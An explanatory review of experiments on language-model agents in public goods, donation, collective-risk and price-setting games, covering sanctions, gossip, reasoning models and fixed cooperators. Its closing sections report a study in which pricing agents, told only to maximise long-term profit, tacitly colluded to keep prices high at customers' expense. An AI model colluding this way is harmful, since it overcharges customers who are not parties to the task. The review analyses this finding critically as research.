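Each agent in the training study by Orzan and colleagues began with random weights and learned the public goods game over about 400,000 rounds. Language-model agents typically play 10 or 15 rounds, and many cooperate from the start. Their underlying models have already learned to continue text from a vast body of human writing and been trained further to follow instructions. In each round, the agent reads a text prompt containing the rules and a record of earlier rounds, then writes its move. Its weights normally stay fixed during play (the fine-tuned pairs of Garcia Segura and colleagues were an exception), so it can adapt only to what the prompt contains.

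Language-model agents don't have to learn by trial and error what a bad reputation is or that free-riding benefits the free-rider, because they already have expectations about both from human writing. A high cooperation rate may therefore come from habit, calculation or a misunderstanding of the rules.

### Seven agents that could reward and punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The program multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members.

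In one group, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions. Each token spent either gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The other group had no sanctions. (According to the paper, only the group with sanctions received the extra 20 tokens, but the published earnings are possible only if everyone did.) The program renamed the agents every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

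If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish agent keeps its tokens unless it expects sanctions. Each agent ends a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything. In the table, an agent is free-riding if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
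|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models towards strategies that serve the individual and harm the group. The evidence is clear for o1-mini, but the figures for o1-preview come from a single run. At low and medium effort, o3-mini rarely free-rode and usually contributed about half its tokens. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what their conclusion predicts, although the high-effort figure also comes from a single run.

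High contributions can also reflect mistakes rather than generosity, as they can among people in public goods experiments. A Llama agent explained that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven without sanctions, that contribution would leave the agent about 15 tokens worse off. The agent also mentioned possible rewards from the others, but it seems to have misjudged what the project itself would return.

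In the human experiment that inspired the design, players punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas no model punished more often than it rewarded. Each punishment leaves the group 4 tokens poorer. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most, 48.1 tokens per round, although Llama contributed five tokens more. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned only 37.0 tokens, less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

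### Gossip among partners who never meet again

These experiments date from early 2025. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a donation game, prompting each agent to pursue its own long-term interest. They paired agents at random each round, never repeating a pair, and only one agent in each pair could give. In one condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

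Without messages, nobody else learns what a donor did, so a selfish agent should never give. With messages, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least cost divided by benefit, the same threshold as before. Everyone refusing to give is still an equilibrium. The table shows how often agents gave when the game had no announced end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
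| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Gossip had a large effect on every model. The Q-learners of Anastassacos and colleagues mostly failed to cooperate even with reliable public labels, because they first had to learn how to use them. Language-model agents can already interpret praise and criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't say which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the researchers explained the two signals, several models cooperated less than with gossip.

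The researchers also added two attackers that never gave, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. But the games were short. The published reputation scores, which count gifts minus refusals, run from −4 to 4, so each agent decided only four times whether to give. That is too few decisions to test whether cooperation would survive the slow drift that undermined it in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

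### Do reasoning models really free-ride more?

Zhu and colleagues disagree with *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They argue that reasoning models respond to incentives, giving when a good reputation will benefit them and refusing when it won't, while ordinary chat models sometimes give when they have nothing to gain. Their best evidence comes from games with a known last round, where a selfish agent should never give. The reasoning models mostly refused to give in these games, even with gossip, but some chat models gave often.

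The table itself shows less of a difference. With gossip, the four models that the researchers class as chat models averaged 0.87 and the four reasoning models 0.85. In the cleanest comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost the same rates with its thinking mode on and off. The classification is also doubtful, because another study describes the instruction-tuned Qwen3-235B it used as having no thinking mode.

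*SODE* (2026), an analysis of social behaviour in language-model agents, reports a third pattern. When agents knew nothing about their partner's reputation, its reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and its instruction-tuned models 20 per cent. Both groups cooperated more with partners that had high public scores, but the reasoning models distinguished more sharply between high and low scorers.

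In a larger comparison, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models differed little in games of coordination and strategic reasoning.

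Cooperation rates also changed between model versions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, while the later Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. A firm that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how its agent treats partners.

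Agents with similar average cooperation rates can have different reasons for cooperating. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, much like the selfish player that imitates a cooperator in the model of Kreps and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

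### What happens when the fixed cooperators leave?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, added fixed cooperators to groups of language-model agents. The fixed cooperators contributed everything in every round regardless of what others did, which makes them simpler than the steering agents in the training study. Each group had ten members, including zero, one or two fixed cooperators. Members started with 10 tokens and played ten rounds. In each round they contributed a share of everything they owned, and the program tripled the pot and divided it equally.

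The 108 sessions covered three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Agents saw each member's contribution in half the sessions and only the average in the other half. The researchers also varied whether agents expected the game to last exactly ten rounds or never end, and ran each combination three times.

Without fixed cooperators, contributions started at about 55 per cent of wealth and fell by roughly 3 percentage points per round. Adding one fixed cooperator almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. Showing each member's contribution helped about as much as adding one fixed cooperator. Of the three models, GPT-4.1 had the highest initial contributions, but they also fell fastest without either intervention.

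In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers and no fixed cooperators. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The number of fixed cooperators an agent had met before had no significant effect overall on how much it gave. The one exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had previously played with two fixed cooperators in a game where contributions were visible. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation.

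This result was almost inevitable because the agents could retain very little of their experience. A trained network stores its experience in its weights, but these agents' weights never changed, and before round 11 the researchers removed everything from their prompts except a summary of each agent's beliefs.

The incentives also changed in round 11. Wealth carries over during the first ten rounds, so an agent that gives tokens away early gets them back through the others' later contributions. The paper states that contributing nothing maximises an agent's payoff while others cooperate, but this is true only within a single round. A new calculation from the payoff formula shows that a selfish agent whose nine partners always contribute 55 per cent of their wealth earns the most by contributing everything in rounds 1 to 8 and nothing in rounds 9 and 10. Round 11 is a single round with strangers,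 so giving brings no later return. An agent that gives less in round 11 may therefore be following its own interest in both parts of the experiment.

The researchers also report that fixed cooperators made the other agents more inclined to free-ride, because those agents contributed less relative to what they expected from the group. Part of this gap follows from how the average is calculated. If the eight language-model agents each give 50 per cent and the two fixed cooperators give 100, each language-model agent sees the others give an average of 61 per cent. An agent that correctly expects this average would appear to free-ride by 11 points, even though it gives as much as every other language-model agent.

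### Agents that ignore what is at stake

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the collective-risk dilemma that Fernández Domingos and colleagues modelled, with all amounts doubled. Six agents start with 40 units each, and if they give less than 120 in total over ten rounds, they lose what they have left with probability p. The researchers tested one model from each of five providers, choosing models that a company might use to run many agents, and ran 3,950 games across all their designs.

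A fair share is 20 units, and cooperation is again worthwhile on average only when the risk p is above one half. Yet four of the five models gave almost the same amount at every positive risk, and four of the five also gave when p was 0, where a contribution benefits nobody.

This is partly because the prompt didn't tell agents what to aim for. The researchers then used neutral wording and told agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total each agent gave.

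| Model | p = 0, original prompt | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless giving at p = 0, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. A very cautious agent might reasonably give 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were not necessarily making a mistake. Caution can't explain why Grok 4.20 gave nearly everything even when there was no risk.

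Some models could identify the better-paying plan but didn't use that answer when deciding what to give. In separate questions, the researchers asked whether giving 2 every round and reaching the target paid more on average than giving nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but the amounts they gave under the original prompt stayed the same.

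Copies of one model that cooperate reliably with each other can also fail to cooperate when a different model joins the group. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, because each gave exactly its fair share. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen3-235B usually gave nothing in the last round. Huynh and colleagues also cite *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, for the finding that repeated play supports cooperation less well when co-players differ.

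### How close do these experiments come to uncertain incentives?

None of these studies gives language-model agents a noisy reading of f and varies the noise. Huynh and colleagues vary the risk but state it in the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a three-player public goods game with factors of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. The agents read the factor and worked examples of the payoffs, and all three games are social dilemmas, so they never have to work out whether contributing is in their own interest. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents playing a stag hunt receive false reports about what others did, but the payoffs stay fixed.

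The hidden-payoff experiment in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* comes closer to testing agents that are unsure whether their interests align. Each agent draws a candidate payoff table at random, with probability proportional to how well the table fits the noisy payoffs the agent has received so far, and plans as if that table were true. However, the prompt also steers the agent towards a cooperative outcome. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan while they learn the payoffs, and gives little evidence about how uncertainty would change their willingness to cooperate.

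Noise might affect language-model agents less than the trained networks. If an agent gives the same amount whether it reads that the risk is 10 or 90 per cent, a less accurate figure is unlikely to change what it gives. But these models are so sensitive to wording that just mentioning uncertainty in a prompt could change their behaviour, and the existing results don't predict in which direction.

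Setting prices is a more realistic case of unknown payoffs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language-model agents set prices for competing firms without knowing how demand depended on price. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales, and the agents had no other way to communicate. They soon cooperated by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

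### When cooperation harms outsiders

A cooperation rate measures only what happens among the players. At f = 1.5, each contribution in the two-player game adds 2 coins to the pair's total. If each contribution also cost someone outside the game 3 coins, a remedy that raised cooperation would cause a net loss of 1 coin for every added contribution.

Price-setting is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose the two delivery firms each pay 4 to deliver a parcel and can charge 6 or 8 (the numbers are invented). Customers send 100 parcels in total if at least one firm charges 6, and 80 if both charge 8. They use the cheaper firm, or split the parcels equally if the prices are the same.

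| | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 8 | 160 | 0 |
| Firm charges 6 | 200 | 100 |

The table gives the firm's profit. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging 8. If both cooperate, their combined profit is 120 higher than if both charge 6. Their customers pay 160 more for the 80 parcels they still send, and lose about 20 from the parcels they no longer send, if those were worth 7 each on average. Cooperation therefore leaves the firms and customers together 60 worse off. It is also easy to sustain, because under grim trigger neither firm gains by undercutting the other if they are at least 40 per cent likely to compete again.

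Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents colluded on prices without being told to. The prompt was a plain instruction to maximise the firm's long-term profit, with no mention of retaliation, price wars or the fact that the rival was also a program. Prices and profits quickly rose well above the levels at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single period. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had shown in 2020 that Q-learners can learn to collude, but only after long and costly training. The result for language models also held with noise, with firms that faced different demand, and with the newer model GPT-5.2.

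Small differences in the prompt's wording affected the prices customers paid. The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in the last lines of their opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned.

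The experiment also gives better evidence about motives than the written explanations in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which may not have determined the agents' moves. Fish and colleagues reset a session to an earlier point, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let play continue. Prices were then substantially higher, so the written reasoning affected the decision. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices for several periods, and to a high price with high ones. Two firms could therefore overcharge their customers, without either asking its agent to cooperate, through the same kind of reciprocity that helps partners escape a prisoner's dilemma.
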